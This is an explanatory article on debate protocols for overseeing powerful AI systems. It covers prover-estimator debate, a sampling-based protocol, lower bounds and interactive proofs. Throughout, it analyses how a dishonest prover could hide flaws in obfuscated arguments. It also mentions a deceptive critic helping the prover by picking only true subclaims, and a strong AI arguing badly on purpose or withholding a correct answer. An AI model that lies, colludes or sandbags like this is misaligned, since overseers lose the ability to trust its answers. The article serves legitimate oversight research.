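### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarises that protocol. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely he thinks each of her claims is to be true, so he no longer has to find the error. This description follows the July 2026 revision of the full paper, which first appeared in June 2025. The revision changed the scoring and a central definition.

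Alice first answers the question yes or no, and Bob states his probability that the answer is yes. The protocol then draws a yes or a no at random with that probability, and Alice receives a small initial reward if the draw matches her answer. After that, each round has four steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into $q$ subclaims that together settle it.
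2. Bob says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. This also fixes his probability for each subclaim.
3. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities. A rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, turns it into a verdict on the current claim. Alice gains if the verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
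4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

In the last round a human judgement replaces the random draw. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. If the rounds are numbered downwards from $d$ to 0, Alice's reward in round $k$ is

$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\, a_k\, (v_k - p_k).$$

Here $p_k$ is Bob's earlier probability, and $v_k$ is 1 for a yes verdict and 0 for a no. Alice's answer sets $a_k$, which is 1 for "too low", $-1$ for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The stakes rise by a factor of $\rho$ each round, where $\rho$ measures how sensitive Alice's argument is to small errors.

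Suppose Alice is lying and splits her false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob assigns a 10% probability to each of the ten possibilities. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the ten are never all true together. The verdict on Alice's claim is therefore always no, which matches what Bob said at the start.

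Alice now has to pick a subclaim and say which way Bob is wrong. With probability 0.9 she picks a true one, and Bob's estimate is 0.1 too low. With probability 0.1 she picks the false one, and his estimate is 0.9 too high. If she says "too low", her average gain, before scaling by the stakes, is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Saying "too high" also gains her nothing on average. If she knew where the flaw was, she could pick that subclaim, say "too high" and gain 0.9. In recursive debate she had an advantage because Bob could not find the flaw, but here she profits only if she knows something about its location that Bob does not.

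### How much small errors may matter

An honest Alice also has to be able to win, and for this her argument must be stable. Let $z_i$ be the correct answer to subclaim $i$ and $z'_i$ the answer in a draw from Bob's probabilities. Let $M$ be the agreed rule for combining the answers. The split is $\rho$-stable if, for any probabilities Bob might give and any $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr[z'_i \neq z_i] \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i \quad \text{implies} \quad \Pr[M(z') \neq M(z)] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

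Suppose a claim is decided by a majority of three subclaims, all of them true. If each subclaim comes out wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong at most 15% of the time, and it reaches 15% when the errors always come in pairs. So $\rho$ is 1.5. If the claim instead depends on ten steps that must all be correct, $\rho$ is 10, because 1% errors in each step can add up to a 10% error if they never coincide. Mathematicians who study how much of its input an algorithm has to read already call this quantity fractional block sensitivity.

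To see why an honest Alice needs stability, suppose she defends a true claim with three true subclaims and a majority vote, and Bob gives the claim a probability of only 40%, so he is off by 0.6. Each round can reduce his error by a factor of at most 1.5, so to stay consistent in the next round he must be off by at least $0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4$ on some subclaim, and Alice picks that one. The stakes rise by a factor of 1.5 each round, so the amount Bob stands to lose does not shrink. In the last round, a human's judgement is used to expose any remaining error.

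If ten steps must all be correct, Bob could spread the same error of 0.6 across them and be off by only 0.06 on each. If the stakes still rose by a factor of 1.5, he would soon have little to lose. Raising them by a factor of 10 would protect Alice, but her initial reward, which depends on her answer to the original question, would then be tiny compared with the rewards in later rounds.

The first preprint got this definition wrong. It required each of Bob's probabilities to be nearly right however the earlier subclaims had turned out, which in effect treated his errors as independent. If three subclaims were each wrong 10% of the time, their majority would then be wrong less than 3% of the time, so errors would shrink as they moved up the argument. But Bob can link his errors by making all three subclaims false in the same 10% of draws, and the majority is then wrong 10% of the time too.

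The revision uses each subclaim's overall probability of error, so it allows for linked errors. The preprint assumed values of $\rho$ below 1, but under the corrected definition $\rho$ is at least 1 whenever the subclaims can affect the conclusion, so errors can grow from one level to the next.

### What an honest estimator has to spend

The main theorem, Theorem 6.1, gives a separate guarantee for each debater. If an honest prover's argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim in it, she receives at least $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ on average, whatever the estimator does and however much compute it has.

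That helps when the weaker AI is the one putting forward the answer. In the usual oversight problem, the powerful AI produces the answer or the plan and therefore plays the prover, while the overseer's AI plays the estimator. For this arrangement the theorem limits what a dishonest prover can gain. For every prover there is an estimator that holds her average reward to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta.$$

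The number $\eta$ is a margin of error that the honest side can choose. A smaller margin costs more, because the estimator needs on the order of

$$\frac{q\, 2^{3q}\, n\, d^2}{\eta^2}$$

calls to the prover, where $n$ is the length of the question.

The factor $q\,2^{3q}$ arises mostly because Bob must give a probability for each of the $2^q$ combinations of true and false subclaims. The factor is 128 for two subclaims per round, 1,536 for three and 16,384 for four. For the ten subclaims in the earlier example it is over ten billion, so the protocol is practical only if Alice splits each claim into very few parts.

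The margin adds a further cost. An honest prover can count on only $\rho^{-(d+1)}$, which is tiny after many rounds, so $\eta$ must be smaller still or a liar could earn as much. The proof sets $\eta = \varepsilon / \rho^{d+1}$ for a small $\varepsilon$. If training reaches the intended equilibrium, the prover is then wrong on fewer than $5\varepsilon$ of the questions. With this choice the estimator's bill is

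$$q\, 2^{3q}\, n\, d^2 \cdot \frac{\rho^{\,2(d+1)}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Suppose every claim depends on a majority of three true subclaims, so that $\rho$ is 1.5, and the debate has ten rounds. To get the prover's error rate below 5%, $\varepsilon$ has to be 0.01. The last fraction is then about 75 million, and the total work is about 11 trillion times $n$, ignoring constants. The complete tree of subclaims has only 59,049 claims at the bottom, so Bob could check all of them with far less work.

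The protocol takes less compute than checking everything only in much larger arguments. In this example, each extra level multiplies the compute by roughly 2.25 and the number of claims by 3. Even with $n$ left out, the protocol takes less compute only after about 90 levels, when the tree has more than $10^{42}$ claims. If only two of the three subclaims are true, $\rho$ rises to 2, the compute grows fourfold per level, and the protocol always takes more compute than checking everything. In general, the protocol can gain an advantage as the tree grows only if $\rho^2$ is smaller than $q$. The formula is an upper bound, and a trained estimator might need much less compute, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

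Brown-Cohen and Irving describe the two AIs' compute as comparable, because earlier recursive protocols could require exponentially more from the honest side. But the estimator still needs more compute than the prover, so an honest side with less compute than its opponent can't meet this condition. The theorem counts the estimator's compute in calls to the prover, so if a dishonest prover switches to a model that takes ten times as much compute to run, each call also takes ten times as much.

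The theorem also assumes that both debaters can draw on the same learned abilities. A commenter asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the two are meant to be the same or similar models, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or the information she was given. He expects a stronger Alice to find arguments that Bob can't defend against. A developer can have a model debate a copy of itself, but an outside evaluator of someone else's model usually can't.

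The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find Bob's strategy. It builds the strategy by gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections used to train neural networks. Each step looks for a way Alice could tell Bob's probabilities from the truth, then adjusts the strategy to remove it. This requires the true answers, which would take exponential compute to find. The resulting strategy can take little compute to run, so the theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists, but training still has to find one.

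UK AISI, whose research agenda covers the protocol, thinks the exponential step is probably necessary and asks for a proof or a counterexample. It also asks whether anyone can remove one of the factors in the bound on the estimator's compute or show that the bound is tight. Another open question is whether a different protocol could make honesty the winning strategy while requiring less compute from the players.

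The guarantee against a lying prover holds only on average over a range of questions, so she may still win on some of them. It also assumes that Bob adapts to a strategy Alice has already chosen. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that removes both limits for the same class of problems.

### Whether the protocol solves the original problem

Barnes, who described the obfuscated argument problem in 2020, praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She called the full paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, "a bit misleading" in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary.

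Barnes had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. A judge can easily avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but will then also reject honest arguments that are long and fragile. Prover-estimator debate has a similar problem, because an honest prover whose argument is unstable may be unable to win. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original post.

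In the factoring debate, for example, the protocol stops Alice from gaining by denying that $N$ has factors. But if an honest prover can support a true theorem only with a proof of 1,000 steps that must all be correct, then $\rho$ is 1,000. The protocol then gives her no useful guarantee, even if she and Bob both know the theorem is true.

Jacob Pfau, a co-author of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, asked Barnes to explain. Pfau thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should see the result as significant. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment, and he and Brown-Cohen had already written that they did not know whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

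Barnes saw two ways debate could still work. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice. Her recipe for constructing them might fail under fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know, and the honest debaters in 2020 might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. She thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as translating a language learned without any parallel texts, but these might be unusual. Second, someone might design a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know where to look if an argument had a flaw. It could then accept long and fragile arguments when they match the debaters' own understanding.

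Independent evidence is the main source of stable arguments, and scientists who combine studies often test for stability by leaving out one study at a time. But Brown-Cohen and Irving point out that a human judge may not be able to tell whether the pieces of evidence are independent.

Many arguments also mix stable and unstable parts. UK AISI notes that most practical computations have at least one step where a single mistake ruins the result, such as the first interpretation of a vague question. The theorem assumes that everyone, including the estimator, knows which steps these are, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

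### Trying it on language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, and they describe their study as the first full test of the protocol. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of several thousand words. Larger commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge at the end of each debate.

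In each round of training, they adjusted the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's answers. Every fifth round, they also updated the prover with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding subclaims the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct final answers.

Neither model learned much. The 1-billion-parameter estimator stayed at about 60% accuracy on the subclaims, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. With the larger models, the estimator's accuracy still fluctuated widely and the prover's average reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it could read the passage.

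Guan and Hou conclude that the failure comes from a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, not from the size of their models. Their evidence is weak. Their prover couldn't split a claim sensibly and training hardly changed it, so it did not really respond to the incentives. The estimator was also trained to match the judge's answers directly, rather than to win the game that the theorem describes. Guan and Hou list model size and short debates among their limitations. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days.

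The experiment also provides little evidence about obfuscation. Guan and Hou did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws or measure how often the prover hid one. They kept the debates short to save compute, which ruled out the long chains of subclaims where hiding a flaw is easiest.

No one seems to have tested the strategy directly on models yet. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for a set of debate questions on which a dishonest AI could use it successfully. Irving thinks the experiments since 2020 have been too weak in various ways to detect the problem, and that this has discouraged people from studying it in detail.

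Pfau suggested a data set that would test how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. A liar could describe a different correct proof, so the honest debater has to argue about which proof is more natural. It is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

Barnes would rather see experiments that test whether well-trained human judges who study each debate closely reach the right answer almost every time. Many studies test only whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin. That takes a large number of debates, which encourages researchers to keep each one cheap and shallow.

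## Debate in which a weak critic only has to sample subclaims

In prover-estimator debate, the AI that checks an argument needs more compute than the AI that makes it. Li and colleagues removed that requirement in October 2026. In their protocol, the checking AI only has to work out how the subclaims support the conclusion, then pick a subclaim at random. It doesn't have to judge any subclaim, or even estimate how likely one is to be true.

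Suppose Alice has finished a social science project and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone has agreed to accept this if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says 66 of them meet both conditions. If most of the 99 don't, then at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, and in that case his chance of picking one she is wrong about is at least 17 in 66, or about one in four.

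If Alice names only 50 papers, a single false one could overturn the majority, and Bob would have a one in 50 chance of picking it. The protocol therefore lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses.

### The rules of the game

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims, a limit $\rho$ on sensitivity and a number of levels $d$. Alice answers the main question yes or no. Each level then has three steps:

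1. Alice splits the current claim into $q$ subclaims and says whether each is true. She loses if the agreed rule, applied to these answers, contradicts what she said about the current claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the figure is above $\rho$, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using odds from the same calculation. It becomes the current claim.

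After $d$ levels, a person judges the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches that judgement.

The protocol needs a rule that always derives the correct answer to a claim from the correct answers to its subclaims. People must also be able to verify easily that a proposed split meets this condition. The rule may reject valid splits that are too hard to check, and a debater who proposes one loses.

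### How well an error can hide

Bob's calculation measures fractional block sensitivity, which is the same quantity as stability in the corrected version of prover-estimator debate. Let $f$ be the agreed rule and $z$ the list of Alice's answers. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims such that reversing all of Alice's answers to them would reverse the result $f(z)$. In the example, any 17 of her 66 papers form a sensitive block.

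The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that one can spread over the sensitive blocks without any subclaim carrying more than 1:

$$\mathrm{fbs}_z(f) = \max \sum_{B} w_B \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_B \ge 0, \quad \sum_{B \ni i} w_B \le 1 \ \text{ for every subclaim } i.$$

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a sum under linear constraints. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts weights on the subclaims themselves and looks for the smallest total that gives every sensitive block at least 1:

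$$\mathrm{fbs}_z(f) = \min \sum_{i} t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad t_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first problem as packing blocks and the second as hitting them. They can also be read as a game of hide-and-seek in which Alice chooses a block to lie about and Bob chooses one subclaim to inspect. Divided by their total, the weights $w_B$ are the probabilities with which Alice should choose each block, and the weights $t_i$, divided by theirs, are the probabilities with which Bob should inspect each subclaim. If both play optimally, Bob finds a false answer with probability $1/\mathrm{fbs}_z(f)$.

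In the example, Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, so the weights of any 17 add up to 1. The total for all 66 is 66/17, or about 3.9. With a very large number of papers, two thirds of which Alice calls true, the value is 4. If a conclusion needs all $n$ subclaims to be true (the AND rule), each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the value is $n$.

| What the conclusion depends on | Fractional block sensitivity |
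|---|---|
| One subclaim | 1 |
| A majority of 99, and Alice says all 99 are true | 2.0 |
| A majority of 99, and Alice says 66 are true | 3.9 |
| The same majority, plus one step that must be correct | 4.9 |
| A majority of 99, and Alice says 50 are true | 50 |
| 99 steps that must all be correct | 99 |

A conclusion that rests on a single subclaim has the lowest possible value, even though one error would ruin it, because Bob knows where to look. The value is higher when a damaging error could be in many different places. Adding one crucial step to a majority vote therefore raises its value by only 1. Bob inspects that step about 20% of the time and each of the 66 papers about 1% of the time.

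These uneven odds make the protocol more flexible than the one-prover proofs of Chen and colleagues, which require the result to stay the same even if a small share of the answers are wrong. By that standard, the argument with one crucial step is barely robust.

### Catching a liar who has unlimited compute

Theorem 4.2 covers every strategy Alice could use, however much compute she has. Suppose her current claim is false. Her answers to the subclaims lead to the wrong result, and the correct answers would lead to the right one, so the subclaims she got wrong form a sensitive block. Bob's weights on that block sum to at least 1, and all his weights sum to at most $\rho$. He therefore picks one of her false answers with probability at least $1/\rho$.

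She then has to defend that false answer at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. After $d$ levels,

$$\Pr[\text{Alice loses}] \ge \rho^{-d}.$$

It doesn't help Alice to know Bob's odds in advance, or to wait for each of his choices before she invents the next split, because the bound holds for every block she could lie about and she can't predict a random draw.

Take a debate with three levels, 99 subclaims per split and a limit of $\rho = 4$. A lying Alice loses a single run with probability at least 1 in 64, so she usually gets away with it. But an honest Alice never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer the first time she does. A liar's chance of surviving 293 runs is less than 1%:

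$$\left(\tfrac{63}{64}\right)^{293} \approx 0.0099.$$

Each run ends with one human judgement, so people answer at most 293 questions. The full tree has $99^3 = 970{,}299$ subclaims at the bottom. Confirming a bare majority at every split would still require checking 125,000 of them. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement, but the debaters would have to work through the entire tree.

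The new protocol also saves more work than prover-estimator debate. For ten levels with a majority of three true subclaims at each split, the earlier protocol's bound was trillions of calls to Alice. The new one reaches 99% detection in 264 runs, in which Alice answers fewer than 8,000 subclaims. As trees grow, the new protocol saves work whenever $\rho$ is smaller than $q$, while the earlier bound required $\rho^2$ to be smaller than $q$.

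Deep debates still require many runs. With ten levels and $\rho = 4$, the judge needs about 4.8 million runs for 99% detection. At a minute per judgement, that would take one person 40 years of full-time work.

Rejecting Alice after a single loss is also harsh if she is honest but fallible. If she wrongly predicts the final human judgement in 1% of runs, she has a 95% chance of losing at least one of the 293 runs. The judge could count losses instead, but would need roughly 8,500 runs to reliably distinguish a 1% loss rate from a rate of 1 in 64. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that an honest Alice is always right.

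### A weak critic and a strong prover

In Li and colleagues' version of debate, Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together, whereas in the 2018 theorem he has to find the false subclaim. In the factoring debate, for instance, he can see that Alice's conclusion requires every interval to be free of factors, and object to the claim that they all are.

The calculation can become large, because the dual has one constraint for every sensitive block and $q$ subclaims can form as many as $2^q - 1$ blocks. A majority vote has a simple formula, but for an arbitrary rule on 99 subclaims Bob could never list all the blocks. The protocol therefore suits claims that have a simple rule or are split into only a few subclaims.

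When the rule is simple and formal, Bob could be an ordinary program, rather than an AI, that does the calculation and makes the random draw. This would also remove the risk that Bob is deceptive and helps Alice by picking only true subclaims.

An honest Alice can't be weak in the same way. Theorem 4.1 guarantees that she wins if she can find a tree of subclaims in which every split stays within the limit $\rho$, and can answer every subclaim in it correctly. If a split takes her time $T_D$ and an answer takes time $T$, one run takes

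$$O\big(d\,(T_D + qT)\big).$$

In the three-level example, she gives 297 answers per run. She must be able to answer any part of the tree that comes up, but she doesn't have to write it all out.

A weak but honest AI can therefore challenge a stronger AI's answer, but it can't defend a correct answer of its own if the subclaims are too hard for it. If the stronger AI loses, the judge can't conclude that the opposite answer is right, because the stronger AI may have had only a sensitive argument for a true claim or may have argued badly on purpose. The protocol can stop a powerful AI from getting a false answer accepted, but it can't make that AI give a correct answer it is withholding.

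A liar could still benefit from extra compute before Bob makes his choice, when people decide whether a split is valid. Alice could search thousands of possible sets of papers for one that looks like a fair sample of the field but isn't. Bob would then find the papers just as she described them, even though the conclusion was false. The theorem rules this out by assuming that people never accept an invalid split.

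### A guarantee for every question

Theorem 4.2 applies to each question separately, so if an AI answers 999 questions honestly and lies about the one that matters, that lie is as likely to fail as any other. The AI could still do well, because prover-estimator debate limits a liar's gains only on average.

The two protocols also differ in what they require of Bob. The earlier one reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best reply. A strategy that works well for Bob against one dishonest Alice may do badly against another, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice.

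In the new protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other debater does. Bob follows the same instructions no matter how Alice plays. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable and tractable, but they report no experiments.

The incentive to be honest may be weak in practice. In the three-level example, an honest Alice wins every run, while a liar can win up to 63 in 64. With ten levels, the liar might lose only about one run in a million. Training would then almost never punish a lie, unless each training debate consisted of many runs.

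### Why no protocol can need far fewer checks

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible for arguments of this kind. In the proof, they merge Bob and the judge into a single honest checker that sees the whole tree of subclaims and can exchange any number of messages with Alice. They limit only $m$, the number of human judgements the checker may ask for.

Suppose every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least $\rho$. Theorem 5.1 states that for any such checker there are two sets of human answers, $O_Y$ and $O_N$, that lead to opposite conclusions but are hard for it to tell apart:

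$$\big|\Pr[\text{accept} \mid O_Y] - \Pr[\text{accept} \mid O_N]\big| \le m\,\rho^{-d}.$$

To be right with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ in both cases, the checker needs at least $(1 - 2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ judgements. With three levels, $\rho = 4$ and 99% reliability, that is 63 judgements. The protocol uses 293, which is less than five times as many.

The proof uses the hide-and-seek game from Alice's side. However the checker divides its questions among the branches at the top of the tree, some sensitive block of branches receives at most $1/\rho$ of them. Inside each of those branches, some block at the next level receives at most $1/\rho$ of that branch's share, and so on down. At the bottom, this leaves a set of questions that makes up at most $\rho^{-d}$ of all those the checker asks. Reversing the human answers to just that set reverses the conclusion, and the checker can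 detect the change only if it asks a question in the set.

An honest helper can't get around the bound, because the helper's questions also count towards $m$. The judge in *Debate is efficient with your time* can read so little only because Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume an all-powerful critic who already knows where the error is. A protocol can move the work of finding the error from the judge to the critic, but Theorem 5.1 still limits how few questions the honest side as a whole can ask to find it.

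The theorem assumes that all the questions at the bottom of the tree are different. If they were all the same, one reply would answer them all. It also treats human judgement as a black box, so the only way to learn what a person would say is to ask. A real Bob might have learned to predict people well enough to know which subclaims look weak, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

In classical complexity theory, a judge who can inspect the program behind the answers, rather than treating it as a black box, can check any problem in PSPACE with one untrusted prover. Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgement, since it would mean reading the code that implements it. They suggest that a better protocol might exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or the limits on her compute.

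### Which arguments would pass

Sampling works badly for step-by-step computations. The natural way to split a transcript is into two halves, both of which must be correct, so each split has a sensitivity of 2. A transcript of a million steps needs about 20 levels of splits, and their sensitivities multiply to $2^{20}$, or about a million, so sampling saves nothing over checking every step.

Barnes, commenting on the 2025 summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, argued that stability matters only in combination with compactness, and that the important thing is how quickly a debate produces evidence about who is lying as it explores the tree. The quantity $\rho^d$ roughly measures this, since an argument can become less sensitive at each split and still take more work to check if it needs more levels.

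A question can have both good and bad arguments. Dividing the possible factors of $N$ into intervals is a bad way to show that $N$ is prime, because a single interval can contain the only flaw. The Miller–Rabin test can use many bases, and a composite number fails for at least three quarters of them, so a few random bases are enough to expose a false claim that $N$ is prime. An honest Alice needs only one good argument, and training should reward her for finding it.

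Medical research gives some idea of how sensitive real evidence is to a few changed outcomes. A trial's fragility index is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to be different for its result to gain or lose statistical significance (Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues, 2024, *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?*). *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery*, a review of 84 studies of this index, reports a median of 3 patients across the 18 studies of particular subspecialties. *Statistical Fragility of Findings From Randomized Phase 3 Trials in Pediatric Oncology* reports a median of 4.5 patients, or 2.6% of those in the trial, for 40 trials with yes-or-no outcomes.

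Suppose Alice reports such a trial, and each subclaim is one patient's outcome. If she must misreport at least 2.6% of the outcomes to produce a false result, Bob can give every patient the same weight, and the sensitivity is at most about 38. He would then need about 175 random checks to have a 99% chance of detecting a false result. But a trial with both median values has only about 173 patients, so he might as well check them all.

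Oeding and colleagues call for interpreting the index more carefully. A result that loses significance has not necessarily reversed, and a trial only just large enough to detect an effect will look fragile even if the effect is real. Combining several trials would usually give a more stable argument than any one of them.

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) found that some results from high-profile economics studies reverse when less than 1% of the data is removed. Bob can still check such a result by sampling if it always depends on the same few data points, because he can concentrate on those, just as he does with one crucial step. Sampling fails when many different small sets of data points could each reverse the result.

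Debate may add little in the easiest cases. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests a related protocol with one prover. In its experiments, a verifier checks a majority vote over many partial views of the data, but it could have estimated the result by sampling about as many views without the prover. Similarly, a judge who can easily assess a paper could read a random selection of the 99. Alice becomes useful when assessing even one paper is a large task that someone has to split further.

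### Correct arguments that fail

Adding redundancy can sometimes make an argument less sensitive. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This lowers the measured sensitivity, but it adds no reliability if the judges share a bias, and UK AISI warns that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time.

Alice also has to be able to answer the new subclaims. In the comments on the 2025 summary, Irving notes that mathematicians can rewrite a problem so that it always has plenty of independent evidence. But an honest Alice may be unable to work out the answers to the rewritten subclaims, in which case the stability doesn't help her.

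An honest Alice who has only a sensitive argument loses unless the judge raises $\rho$ enough to accept it, which requires more runs. A limit of 50 is enough for an argument that rests on a bare majority of 99 papers, but with three levels, 99% detection then takes about 576,000 runs instead of 293.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could avoid this drawback for mathematical subclaims by proving them in Lean and debating only the less exact ones. This would work well if every important question divided neatly into formal proofs and noisy evidence, but the researchers call that an optimistic hope. A long legal or historical argument may depend on every step, and nobody can write those steps in Lean.

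## What a judge can check with no honest debater at all

The honest critic in Li and colleagues' protocol has so little to do that an ordinary program could sometimes replace it. The judge would then face the strong system, Alice, without an AI of its own. Cryptographers have studied this arrangement since the 1980s as interactive proofs, in which a powerful, untrusted prover tries to convince a weak judge. As in Li and colleagues' protocol, such a judge can reject false answers but can't make Alice give the true one.

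### Catching a false count with random numbers

Suppose a lamp lights when at least one of two switches is on. Alice claims that all four settings of the switches light it, although only three do. The judge could try all four, but with 100 switches and complicated wiring there would be $2^{100}$ settings. A method that works for both cases turns the wiring into algebra. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the formula

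$$g(x, y) = x + y - xy$$

gives 1 if the lamp lights and 0 if it doesn't. Everyone calculates modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101.

1. Alice sends a formula for how many settings of the second switch light the lamp, given the position $x$ of the first. The true formula is $x + 1$. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so to defend her total of 4 she has to send a different one, such as $2x + 1$.
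2. The judge checks that her values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, then draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 37. Her formula gives 75 there, and the true one gives 38.
3. Alice now has to defend the claim that $g(37, 0) + g(37, 1) = 75$. She sends a formula for $g(37, y)$, again a false one. The judge draws a second random number, works out $g$ at that point and compares.

The formula has a value at 37 even though no switch has that position. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so Alice's false line matches the true one at no more than one of the 101 numbers. Over both rounds, the chance that her lie goes undetected is below 2%.

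With $n$ switches, a formula of degree at most $k$ in each variable and arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, a false claim passes with probability at most $nk/p$. For 100 switches, degree 10 and a prime near $10^{12}$, that is one in a billion after 100 rounds. Alice's compute doesn't change this bound, because she has to send each formula before the judge draws the next number, and two different formulas of degree at most $k$ in one variable agree on at most $k$ of the $p$ possible numbers.

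In 1992, Shamir extended this kind of argument to prove that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems a polynomial-time judge can check by questioning one untrusted prover. The 2018 debate theorem also reached PSPACE, but with two debaters. As in that theorem, an honest prover may need exponential time, since an honest Alice would have to add up results over all $2^{100}$ settings.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, in *Delegating Computation* (2015), made such proofs doubly efficient. They had in mind a customer who pays a large computer to run a program and wants to check the result. For a circuit of $S$ gates, an honest prover needs time polynomial in $S$. As Chen and colleagues restate the theorem, the judge needs

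$$O\big(\sigma\,(n + D \cdot \mathrm{polylog}(S))\big)$$

steps to keep the chance of accepting a false result below $2^{-\sigma}$. Here $n$ is the length of the input, polylog means some fixed power of the logarithm, and the depth $D$ is the longest chain of gates in which each needs the output of the one before. A circuit with a billion gates might have a depth of only 1,000, and checking it would then take far less work than running it. If each step depends on the previous one, the depth is close to a billion and the judge saves nothing.

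### Why human judgement gets in the way

Both results depend on evaluating the computation at meaningless points, such as position 37 for a switch that has only positions 0 and 1. If one step of the program is to ask a person whether a study has a clear flaw, the judge would have to ask about a "study" whose description contains random numbers instead of zeros and ones, a question nobody could answer.

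A proof relativises if it still works when all parties can consult an oracle, whatever the oracle's answers are. UK AISI's alignment team holds that an interactive proof must relativise to matter for AI safety. Debate does, unlike the classical proofs with one prover.

The difficulty extends beyond one technique. Consider computations of $t$ steps that consult a random oracle, whose answers are independent coin flips. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that no protocol with a single prover can check all such computations if the number of questions the judge asks the oracle becomes a vanishing fraction of $t$ as $t$ grows. This holds even if the judge can exchange many messages with Alice and do more computing than the original task required.

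For example, suppose a contract is good only if people would approve all 1,000 of its clauses. People would reject one clause, but the judge doesn't know which. Alice lies about that clause and sends exactly the messages an honest prover would send for a good contract, so the judge can discover the lie only by asking people about that clause. To accept every good contract and at most a third of the bad ones, the judge must ask about 667 clauses.

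Because lying in this way takes no more compute than honesty, Barbara and colleagues could extend the theorem to protocols that only try to stop liars with limited compute. In some tasks, Alice must first find a witness, such as the research plan in the caffeine example. Barbara and colleagues also proved that her messages in these tasks can't be much shorter than the longest possible witness, even if the judge may ask many more questions than the program would. The first theorem doesn't apply to doubly-efficient debate because an honest debater goes through every step for the judge.

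### Spot checks on a tolerant computation

Chen and colleagues doubt that a judge can count on an honest debater, so they looked for cases that the impossibility theorem leaves open. Debate needs two equally able AIs and training that actually gives them a reason to oppose each other. Chen and colleagues are also not convinced that lying is always harder than refuting a lie.

Chen and colleagues' main condition is that the computation is $\varepsilon$-robust, meaning its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. If later questions depend on earlier answers, they are recomputed after each change. Chen and colleagues consider this condition natural for human judgement, which already contains errors, since a result that a few errors could reverse would not mean much. Robustness also implies a fractional block sensitivity of at most about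 $1/\varepsilon$.

Suppose the caffeine review uses 100,000 human judgements and tolerates 1% wrong answers. Alice writes down every question with its answer and reports a false conclusion. If the conclusion follows from her record, more than 1,000 of the answers in it must be wrong. The judge picks $k$ entries at random and asks people about those, and the chance of missing every wrong answer is at most

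$$(1 - \varepsilon)^k = 0.99^k.$$

That is 13% for 200 questions and just under 1% for 459. At a minute each, 459 questions take one person less than eight hours. The number of questions would be the same even if the review used a billion judgements. This arithmetic covers only the sampling and leaves out the constant and logarithmic factors that most of the full protocols add.

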